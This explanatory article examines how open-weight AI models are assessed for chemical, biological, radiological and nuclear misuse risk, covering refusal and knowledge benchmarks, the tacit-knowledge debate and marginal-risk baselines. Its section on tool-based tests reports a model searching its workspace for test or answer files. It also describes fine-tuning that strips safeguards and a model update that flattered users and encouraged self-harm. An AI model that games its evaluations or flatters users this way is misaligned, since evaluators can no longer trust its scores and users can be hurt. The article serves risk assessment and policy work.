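# Assessing the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse risk of open-weight AI models, from design to downstream adaptation

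## What is an open-weight model, and why is its misuse risk assessed differently?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are available for anyone to download. The safety debate about such models concerns foundation models, such as those behind chatbots. These are large models that a developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks, including translation, programming and answering questions about chemistry. Public bodies, companies and research groups now try to judge how far an open-weight model could help someone cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) harm. This differs from assessing a chatbot that stays on its developer's computers, mostly because the developer has less control over a model once its weights are released.

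The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, explained how AI models work in a report required by a 2023 executive order. A model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, and its weights are the numbers that largely determine what that output contains. The developer trains the model on an enormous number of examples, adjusting the weights so that the outputs come closer to the developer's objective. For a language model, the examples add up to trillions of tokens, which are small pieces of text. The result is a very large file of numbers, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer.

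They can also change it. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data, such as text in a language the original training covered poorly. It takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and NTIA expected that difference to keep growing.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, points out that open source traditionally means public code, data and methods. Many "open" AI releases leave out the training data or part of the code. A user can alter such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what went into it.

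### From hosted service to free download

Developers can offer different degrees of access to a model. In the most closed arrangement, the developer keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers use the model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Some closed developers also let customers fine-tune a model this way, on the developer's terms. In between, a developer may share the weights only with vetted researchers, attach a restrictive licence, or widen access step by step (staged release). In the most open arrangement, anyone can download the weights for free.

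A single model can move along this range in days. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, offered the model as a hosted service on October 23, 2026 and promised the full weights by November 4. Giving away an expensive product can make commercial sense. When Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July, demand exceeded the company's computing capacity within three days, and it stopped taking new subscribers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights lets other organisations host the model, which could spread it far beyond Moonshot's machines.

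The boundary between open and closed models is partly a matter of convenience. The sensible definition for a study of misuse is the one in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which counts any foundation model with widely available weights as open, even if its licence forbids some uses, because developers struggle to enforce such terms and malicious users can ignore them.

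### What changes once the weights are public

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are built into the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. Others are applied outside it, such as filters that screen questions and answers, checks on who the customer is, and staff who watch for abuse and close accounts.

Testing of a closed model shows that outer filters can make up for weak refusals in the model itself. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, covers several versions of an OpenAI model that shared the same weights but had different safeguards. With the outer biological filters off, an early version rarely refused the requests in one of the tests. Every version with the full set of safeguards refused them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request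 in that test. Customers using the finished service would never have seen the early version's weakness, because the filters blocked what the model failed to refuse.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without filters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes publishing filters alongside a model as worthwhile, although users can trivially disable them. Safeguards inside the model travel with the weights, but users can alter the weights. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically hope only to make the work burdensome. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) similarly holds that someone who hosts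 an open-weight model can get around its safeguards, however well it resists manipulative prompts. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often missed the change.

Users can also bypass a closed model's safeguards with prompts known as jailbreaks, and fine-tuning through an API can weaken them. However, the developer of a closed model can still respond when problems appear. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could stop offering that model,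 but it could not retrieve the copies. Removing a model from one website also does little to stop its spread. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which, as NTIA notes, no single party controls distribution.

Releasing a model's weights also removes most of the developer's ability to monitor its use. The developer cannot see how the model is used on someone's own hardware. But many users rent computing power, and Kapoor and colleagues note that companies specialising in hosting models know which ones they are running and might cooperate with developers. NTIA adds that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand to remove them has some chance of working. Even these limited controls do not reach small models that users run on their own hardware.

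Several groups can also be involved in developing and distributing an open-weight model. One group might publish it, a second fine-tune it, a third merge it with another model, and a fourth put the result online in a different country. Casper and colleagues warn that any of them could introduce a harmful behaviour, and that it becomes hard to say who is responsible for the damage.

With a closed model, an assessor can reasonably judge the whole service, including its filters and the staff who can fix problems after release. With an open-weight model, the assessor has to consider the model without those protections, as well as the versions other people could make from it. An error in the assessment is also more serious, because the developer cannot withdraw the model once the error is discovered.

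### What openness is good for

Many people want open weights for the same properties that make misuse harder to control. A hospital or bank can run a model on its own computers without sending confidential records to an outside company. A business can build on a model that no supplier will alter or retire. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, lists both advantages and says some of the institute's own safety research depends on access to weights.

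Of the benefits of open weights, independent safety research probably bears most directly on misuse. Outside researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, with enabling such work on a system near the frontier. Open weights also let researchers repeat an experiment years later, which they cannot do with a closed model once its developer has retired it. Kapoor and colleagues caution that some research also needs the training data, which the weights do not reveal.

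They also argue that open weights spread power more widely. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it will do for every user, while open weights let a community set other limits, add its own language, or compete with the original developer. The same freedom lets someone remove a limit on CBRN help, and no one has found a way to allow the other changes while preventing that one. Özcan and colleagues concede that few studies examine the economic gains from open-weight models specifically, and they infer the likely value from research on open science and open-source software.

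### Hazard, capability and risk

CBRN misuse means deliberately using a model to help develop, obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or materials against people. People discussing it often confuse hazard, capability and risk. A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a dangerous pathogen. A capability is something the model can do, such as answering expert-level biology questions correctly. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

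Suppose an event that would kill a million people has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, the same as for an accident that is certain to kill 100 people every year. This is why assessors take CBRN misuse seriously even where they think it improbable. But their conclusions depend heavily on the probability they assume. If the true chance is one in a million, the expected toll falls to one death a year. There is no long record of such events from which to estimate the probability. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far should not count as evidence of safety, since the models keep getting more capable.

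A capable model does not necessarily pose a large risk. Someone has to want to cause harm, obtain materials and carry out practical work, and the model has to give them help they could not easily get elsewhere. The risk added by that help is called the marginal risk. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what current biosecurity tests of AI models measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Most published scores measure capability, including every figure for the gap between open and closed models.

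### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The best open-weight model is about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this gap on December 3 from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The top closed model scored 368.

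These lags depend on the date they are measured. Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a stronger open-weight model appears. Raschka's figures show no steady narrowing of the lag at launch: it was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, and 175 for Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, 2026. Developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lags longer.

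In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the leading closed models by six to seven months on a version of its Epoch Capabilities Index built from cybersecurity tests. The open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between closed models from March (157) and April (162 and 165), while the leading closed models had by then reached 171 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Some of these scores rest on only a few tests. For general capability, *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of its estimates, gives an average gap of four months for the first part of 2026.

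Other evaluators disagree about which ability lags more. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be level overall with a closed model from the previous December, but level on cybersecurity with one from February. The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. This may partly be because developers can tune a model to a test they have seen. The range of six to twelve months that Casper and colleagues quoted comes from work published in 2024 and 2025 and is now out of date as a general figure.

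None of these numbers measures CBRN capability, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cybersecurity results. The closest evidence is a finding by the nonprofit SaferAI, reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind leading closed models on both biology and cybersecurity tasks and refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it received. Dual-use tasks have both legitimate and harmful uses, so the finding does not by itself show that the model could help with a weapon. It does suggest that downloadable models gain biology abilities soon after closed models do.

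### The model lifecycle

Decisions that affect the risk begin long before anyone downloads a file and continue long after. The model lifecycle has four stages.

| Stage | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer chooses the model's purpose, size and intended abilities | Developers and their funders |
| Training | The developer selects data, trains the model, builds in safeguards and tests the result | Developers, sometimes with outside evaluators |
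| Release | The developer decides who gets access, to which parts and on what terms | Developers, hosting platforms, regulators |
| Downstream adaptation | Other people fine-tune, merge, host and pass on the model | Companies, researchers, hobbyists, hosting platforms and possibly attackers |

Casper and colleagues divide the technical work more finely, into data curation, training, evaluation, deployment and monitoring after deployment. Özcan and colleagues instead divide the people involved into those who build and fund models, those who assess models and set standards, and the governments and agencies that enforce rules and prepare society for misuse. The developer has most control in the first two stages and gives up much of it at release. After that, the people using the model may never have dealt with the developer and may not know how their copy differs from the original.

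## Why is it not enough to judge a model's individual answers?

Output-level evaluation judges a model by whether its individual answers contain harmful or expert-level information, or whether it refuses to give any. Testers send the model a fixed list of questions, score each reply and report a percentage. These tests are popular because they are cheap, anyone with the questions can repeat them, and readers can compare dozens of models by a single number. But the percentage means different things depending on what the testers counted.

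### What testers ask and what they score

Refusal tests count how often a model declines to answer. One detailed example is *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), built at SecureBio. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 biology questions. A model should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks, and answer the other 144. The team put every question to each of 52 models ten times, with no earlier conversation and no tools. Three smaller AI models then voted on whether each reply contained what the questioner wanted. If it did, it counted as a failure to refuse, even if it came with warnings. The scoring did not cover whether the reply was correct.

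Models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 risky questions. The open-weight models all fell in the lower half, and the highest refusal rate among them was 47.1%, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The most cautious model overall, which refused 96.4% of the risky questions, also refused almost a quarter of the harmless ones.

Knowledge tests count correct answers instead. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the company's first open-weight model, with 12 other open models on four sets of biology questions. In three of the sets, each question lists several statements, and a model scores only if it selects every true one and no false one. On the virology set, Beam scored 52%, against 21.1% for human experts. On a set about practical laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam came first with 61%, and all 13 models scored above 31%, which is itself higher than the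 median expert's score. Small technical details can change such results. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, and Reflection AI had to remove it so that the scoring software would not treat their answers as missing.

Reflection AI also says that a high score on the general biology questions in its tests does not show that the model can complete a laboratory workflow, or that a person would do better work by using it.

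### Refusals measure safeguards that may not survive release

Refusal tests are limited because they measure safeguards that anyone who downloads the model can change or remove. Once one person shares an altered version, others can download it, so even a user with no technical skill may never see the refusals that the testers recorded.

A second round of testing by Marshall and colleagues shows how much a refusal rate can depend on things outside the model. In July 2026, only weeks after the first round, they repeated their test on four closed models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the risky questions, up from 45.5%. The refusal rate fell by 15 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and by 12 for xAI's Grok 4.20, and barely changed for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. None of Gemini's refusals in the first round came from the service around the model, but nearly all did in the second.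 A filter of this sort helps protect the hosted service but would not protect a downloaded copy.

Refusal rates are also a poor guide to what a model could do if it stopped refusing. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the refusal rates of 32 models and a functional risk score, which estimates how hazardous the biological sequences they produced would be as biology rather than as text. This doesn't show that refusals make no difference, since the five models that refused more than 90% of requests all had risk scores of 1.1% or lower. Among the other 27, the models that refused more tended to have higher risk scores (a correlation of 0.47), apparently because they were also more capable. A weak model can comply with every request and still produce nothing that works. After allowing for refusal rates, biological ability correlated strongly with functional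 risk (0.82).

A high refusal rate is only weak reassurance about an open-weight model, although a low one is a warning. The assessor needs to know how capable the model is when it does answer.

### From "information" to "capabilities"

Refusal tests usually count any substantive answer to a risky question as a failure, but critics argue that much of the information is already public. *Propaganda or Science*, a forum post about open models and bioterrorism, argues that a model's information adds danger only if people can't easily get it elsewhere and the lack of it is a significant obstacle to making a weapon. Refusing to give information that people could get just as easily from a textbook therefore protects nobody.

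This objection is strong for single facts but weaker for sustained help. Someone working from public sources still has to find them, judge which are right and combine them, and a model may do much of that work for a person without scientific training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts argue that general-purpose AI already makes developing chemical or biological weapons somewhat easier than internet access alone does. A test of isolated facts could therefore exaggerate the danger of a single answer while underestimating how much a long exchange would help.

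The same problem came up when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted its guide to the risks of generative AI. The April 2024 draft listed "CBRN Information" as one of 12 risks. In June, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to NIST AI 6001 RFC* asked NIST to rename it "CBRN Capabilities". The Center thought the original category was too broad, because it included general facts about naturally occurring pathogens and substances that might endanger only one person, and too narrow, because it left out models that could tutor a novice through practical work or direct automated laboratory equipment. It proposed covering any AI capability, including easier access to information, that could enable society-scale harm through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear means.

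The Center also asked NIST to separate the four kinds of weapon, since each calls for different precautions, and to recommend actions before training, during training, at deployment and afterwards. The CBRN recommendations that the Center cited from the draft all concerned training data. The Center argued that with open weights, a developer's decision to leave hazardous material out of the training data is "far from final", because other people can add it later.

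NIST made some of the requested changes. The final guide, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as NIST AI 600-1, appeared in July with a category called "CBRN Information or Capabilities", whose definition now includes "design capabilities" as well as information. The guide still groups the four kinds of weapon together, and its wording about other dangerous materials is no tighter than before. NIST consulted many groups, so others besides the Center may have asked for design capabilities to be included.

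The final text meets more of the request on the stages of development. NIST recognises that risks can arise in design, development, deployment, operation and decommissioning. It suggests that organisations write a test plan before they develop highly capable models, and that they evaluate both risky capabilities and the strength of safeguards before deployment and on an ongoing basis. It also suggests having a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable. All of this is voluntary, and some of it is poorly suited to open-weight models. For example, NIST suggests making sure that systems can be deactivated when necessary, but no developer can deactivate copies on other people's computers. NIST covers deliberate misuse of foundation models in more detail in a separate document, AI 800-1.

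Stewart (2024), in *A Framework to Evaluate the Risks of LLMs*, started from weapons production instead of AI development. Stewart, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, grouped the possible contributions of large language models (LLMs) into five broad categories:

- brainstorming a production process
- giving technical assistance
- writing code for simulations
- helping to design parts
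- linking to manufacturing services

Stewart expected brainstorming to add little to what books and websites offer, and thought restricting it would usually be disproportionate. Designing parts and linking to manufacturers were still future prospects when he wrote. For any of the five, he would ask whether the model can produce relevant output at all, whether it adds anything new, whether it is reasonable to expect a developer to prevent it, whether the law forbids it, and how practical control would be given the spread of open models. The law can matter even when the information is already public. Export controls cover technical assistance related to weapons, so a model that gives such assistance to a foreign national might breach them.

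Stewart's categories describe kinds of work that a model might do for someone, often over many exchanges. Single questions can sample that work but cannot show how much of it the model could complete. Stewart also wanted a separate study of each weapon type, much as the Johns Hopkins Center did.

### The model's lifecycle and the path to harm

People who call for assessment "at every stage" do not always mean the same stages. The Johns Hopkins Center and NIST mean stages in the life of a model, such as training and deployment. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) refers to five stages in "the biothreat creation process", which are steps a person would have to take. An assessment can cover one set of stages thoroughly and very little of the other.

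Developers, hosting platforms and people who modify models make the decisions over a model's lifecycle. A person or group that wants to hurt others has to plan, obtain what they need, do the practical work and carry out an attack without anyone stopping them. Suppliers, police, customs officers and health agencies can intervene along this path from intent to harm, whichever model the attacker uses. Export controls, for instance, make equipment harder to get without changing any AI system. But filtering a model's training data changes only the model, so the equipment is still just as easy to buy.

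An output test covers only the version of the model that the testers had, and only one step in developing a weapon, when someone asks the model a question. In *Public Safety*, a chapter of its 2024 report on open weights, NTIA wanted experts to judge open models against the whole process of developing a weapon, because design information may not be the highest barrier. Someone still has to physically produce the material, which takes expertise and laboratory equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that accuracy on written or computer-based tasks may not predict performance on laboratory work from start to finish.

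Intent is even harder to judge from a model's answers. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the outlet that people with the skills to use a bioweapon do not necessarily want to. This is reassuring about trained biologists, but less so about people who already want to cause harm and lack the training, for whom a capable model might make the most difference.

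Help with one step can matter even when an attack requires many. Suppose an attempt has four independent steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of success. The whole attempt then has a one-in-10,000 chance. If a model made one step certain, the chance would rise to one in 1,000, which is ten times higher but still small. If the attacker could already do that step, the model would add nothing. NIST likewise says the effect depends on which barriers stop malicious actors and how well AI helps overcome them. The percentage of questions a model answers correctly is not enough to determine either.

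### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Many people who doubt that AI models add much to the danger base their argument on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to write down. A written protocol rarely makes someone a competent laboratory scientist. If weapons work depends on this kind of skill, a model that produces text should be of limited use to a novice.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) think the need for tacit knowledge, or skills that people cannot easily put into words, protects people less than safety assessments assume. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, which the research organisation RAND published in December 2025, they argue that assessments built on tacit knowledge and inadequate benchmarks may create a false sense of security. In an earlier version, they called it a mistake to assume that developing biological weapons requires such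 knowledge.

The argument depends heavily on how tacit knowledge is defined. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, explains that the RAND authors break tacit knowledge down into separate capabilities, each of which someone could make explicit. On this view, the barrier consists largely of advice that nobody had written down. Once a person can put know-how into words, it is no longer tacit, and a model might be able to supply it.

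The strongest reply is *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, objects to definitions that reduce tacit knowledge to laboratory tips. She accepts that scientists who work side by side can put some tacit knowledge into words. But individuals also have skills they are unaware of, teams know things that no single member knows, and organisations have habits that help or hinder learning. An AI system's instructions, however good, are explicit knowledge. A novice may be unable to spot errors in them or adapt them to local equipment and conditions.

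Ouagrham-Gormley's historical evidence comes from state weapons programmes. In one Soviet case, a production site received detailed protocols and samples from the institute that had designed a weapon, and still took five years to produce it. Scientists from the institute had to work alongside the site's staff, and adapting the process to the new site took three of those years. She also criticises assessments that stop at the earliest stage of development and ignore the difficulty of making all the later stages work together.

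This evidence weighs heavily against the idea that good instructions are enough. It weighs less against the idea that a patient, interactive assistant would be, because Soviet factories had none. State programmes also aimed for large-scale production, while a small group might accept a much smaller amount. RAND's evidence has the opposite weakness. Brent and McKelvey relied on past cases and on conversations with three AI models from 2024, so their argument also rests partly on model outputs. Such conversations can show that a model gives useful guidance, but not that an untrained person could follow it.

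Some developers have tried to test tacit knowledge directly. OpenAI used an unpublished set of multiple-choice questions about practical problems, whose answers were meant to be known only to people who had done the work. In August 2025 every model it tested beat 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. Brent and McKelvey could take this as a sign that models already hold much of the supposedly unwritten knowledge. Ouagrham-Gormley could answer that multiple-choice questions cannot capture the kind of knowledge she means.

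A better approach is to measure what people achieve with a model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI help did much better on computer-based biology tasks, but a randomised laboratory trial that Marshall and colleagues summarise found no statistically significant overall benefit from mid-2025 models. This is roughly what one would expect if hands-on skill still matters, but it does not show that lack of skill will remain a barrier. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned in 2024 that machines were taking over a growing share of laboratory work, which could reduce the need for human skill whether or not a model can teach it.

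### Models that search and use tools

The standard question-and-answer test also examines only a single reply, although people hold long conversations with models. *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, which presents a method for estimating risk across whole conversations, notes that harmful behaviour often emerges in them. It also criticises tests that report one score with no confidence bounds, since a fixed list of prompts covers a tiny part of what users might say.

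Many models now work as agents that search the web, write and run programs, check the results and try again. An agent can look up facts it didn't learn in training, so a low score on a closed-book test is less reassuring than it used to be. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) recommend that biosecurity tests give agents relevant tools and cover a wide range of tasks. They prefer that a program, rather than human or AI judges, score the finished work, and they want precisely specified human results for comparison.

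Reflection AI ran two tasks from that benchmark alongside its question sets. One was a computer-based design task in which models could use programming tools and biology software for up to two and a half hours. Beam passed 23 of 28 scored attempts (82.1%) and ranked eleventh of 13 models, despite coming first on the pathogen questions. GLM-5.2, second on those questions, passed every attempt. Beam's rank on the questions therefore did not predict its rank on the design task, though the comparison is rough because the task had only ten problems and the top five models on the question set scored within one percentage point of each other.

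Tests that give models tools have their own problems. Beam was one of the two models that searched their workspace most actively for information about the evaluation, looking for files whose names suggested tests or expected answers. None of the searches found anything that could have helped, but testers now have to plan for the possibility that one will. Tool-based tests also judge only what a model produces on a computer, and Reflection AI cautions that passing the automatic checks does not show that a design would work in a laboratory.

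### What answer tests are still good for

Answers are still worth testing despite these objections. Marshall and colleagues call studies with human participants "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained". Nobody could run one for every new model, let alone every modified copy of an open one. A question set can cover 52 models, and testers can rerun it whenever something changes.

Repeating tests is especially useful with open weights. Three of the four closed models in the July re-run had changed within weeks, so their earlier scores no longer applied to the services people were using. The weights in a downloaded file do not change in this way, so testers can run the same questions on the original model and on altered versions to see what the alterations did.

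Detailed results can also reveal particular faults. Marshall and colleagues found one topic, which they left unnamed for safety, on which most of the 52 models answered every risky question. Even the four models with the highest refusal rates had a gap in their refusals on this topic. An overall score of 95% would have hidden that gap, and a developer who learns of it before release can still address it.

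Such tests stop being useful once developers train models towards them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that a model can improve on a benchmark without gaining the underlying ability, and that simple statistical patterns are enough to solve some biological benchmarks. Marshall and colleagues withhold some questions to detect models that have learned the test.

Answer tests are best used to decide which models need closer and more expensive study. A model that outscores specialists on biology questions is a good candidate for a laboratory trial, however often it refuses, but a model is a poor candidate if it does badly even with tools and after serious attempts to get the best out of it.

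## Compared with what should the risk be measured?

People can cause harm without AI, and they can already get help from the models that exist. The risk of publishing another model's weights is therefore a difference between two situations. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the amount by which open foundation models increase society's risk from deliberate misuse, compared with closed models, older technologies such as web search, or some other point of reference. As a formula:

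marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the weights − risk in the comparison situation

The baseline is the situation used for comparison. Absolute risk is the total danger in the situation being assessed, whatever its sources. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains why assessors tend to prefer measuring the difference from the baseline. Catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so nobody can reliably estimate the total, but assessors may still be able to tell whether one situation is more dangerous than another.

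Estimating the baseline risk needs as much work as assessing the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts with a scenario in which nobody uses a language model. It estimates each step of that scenario from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert advice, and only then estimates what language models would add.

### The six-point framework

Kapoor and colleagues borrowed from threat modelling, a method in computer security, to set out six steps for assessing one kind of misuse at a time:

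1. Identify the threat. The assessor describes the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person or group might be, since a lone individual and a state have very different resources.
2. Describe the existing risk, which is the danger of this misuse without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, including technical ones, such as filters that catch scam emails, and legal ones.
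4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. An open model might only repeat what is on Wikipedia, or create a problem that existing defences already handle.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against anything new. Defences also improve, sometimes with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve and how quickly attackers will adopt them.

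They applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the new models too. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models had made such images much easier for non-experts to produce, there were already victims, and good defences were hard to find. Nobody can recall the weights in either case, so irreversibility alone does not determine how much risk a release adds.

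These verdicts date from February 2024 and may no longer hold. The verdict on software flaws depended on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that more capable models would not dramatically favour attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents that find previously unknown security flaws, so an assessor would have to repeat the steps today.

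Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. The 2023 biosecurity study was missing four of the six steps, including existing risk and evidence of marginal risk. It examined what someone could learn from an open model about pathogens that cause pandemics, and recommended preventing the spread of model weights. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI points out that the study did not compare this information with what was already on the internet. RAND and OpenAI later made that comparison and found that the models of the time gave no significant advantage.

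An incomplete analysis does not show that the marginal risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues say only that such studies are not enough to demonstrate an increase. They also acknowledge that their framework covers only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of, and that it offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding one.

### How NTIA adopted the comparison

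The US government took up the same idea later in 2024. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of the agency's report on open weights, defines marginal risks as the additional risks that widely available weights introduce compared with closed foundation models or with other technologies. Most organisations that commented on the question agreed with this approach, including Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. NTIA chose it because it did not want the government to restrict open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

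A risk had to meet three conditions to count as marginal:

- It is greater for foundation models with open weights than for those without.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from AI models outside the report's definition, such as those with fewer than 10 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights).
- It comes from future releases, over and above the open-weight models already in circulation.

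This test is demanding because a risk has to meet all three conditions. If a new open model gives dangerous help that people can already get from an older open model, the risk fails the third condition, however dangerous the help is. But NTIA added that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. The three conditions were meant to show which risks a policy on open weights could affect, and a risk that fails the test may still need a different policy.

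The size limit in the second condition is outdated. NTIA itself expected newer models with fewer than 10 billion parameters to match older, larger ones. As small models improve, the baseline rises, and a larger model appears to add less risk.

NTIA also noted that researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after people have downloaded it. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* called it "extremely difficult" to quantify marginal risks and benefits, even with perfect predictions of how well future models would perform. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* therefore advised the government to monitor developments rather than restrict open weights at that time.

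### How the baseline can reverse a verdict

Studies of CBRN misuse usually compare a model with web search, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of California, Berkeley. That comparison shows how much more someone can do with AI than without it. It also tends to make each new model look more dangerous than the last, because models improve much faster than search engines.

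A new model can look risky when compared with human experts but add little risk when compared with other open-weight models. The models' scores on OpenAI's test of unwritten laboratory know-how look worrying beside those of most human experts. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b performed about as well as open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Its release therefore added little risk compared with those models.

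The comparison with closed models is the easiest to get wrong. The relevant baseline is the help a would-be attacker could actually get from the hosted service, because a closed model's safeguards may keep them from using its full ability. On raw ability alone, a new open release would hardly ever add risk, since the best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. But an open model that is months behind could add a great deal of risk if the closed model's safeguards work well, and much less if they are easy to get around. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want assessors to examine how good a closed model's defences are before assuming that closed release is safer.

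A Chinese framework, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), compares open models mainly with the best closed ones. It proposes the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed models, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes the open-weight GLM models.

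This scheme spares small developers expensive tests, but its standard shifts as closed models improve. A model that would have needed a full audit one year could qualify for light treatment the next, despite being no less capable. Tse and colleagues partly guard against this with fixed "red lines", which are outcomes they consider unacceptable whatever other models can do. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer can't control who uses it or how they change it.

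In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga (2025) distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used. Two companies could therefore both report a small marginal risk but measure it against different baselines.

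### When the baseline keeps moving

The choice of baseline can matter a lot. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 out of 100 on a test of relevant skills. Five more models then come out, each scoring 2 points above the last. A reviewer blocks any release that scores at least 5 points above its baseline.

| Release | Score | Gain over the previous model | Gain over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
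| First | 52 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Third | 56 | 2 | 6 |
| Fourth | 58 | 2 | 8 |
| Fifth | 60 | 2 | 10 |

If the reviewer compares each model with the one before it, all five pass, even though the total rises by 10 points. The third release fails if the reviewer keeps the original model as the baseline. Measurement error makes the problem worse, because with an error of 3 points either way, each comparison with the previous model could show "no clear difference". Test points are not units of risk, so the 10-point rise might matter enormously or hardly at all, but a reviewer can't find out by looking only at the latest step.

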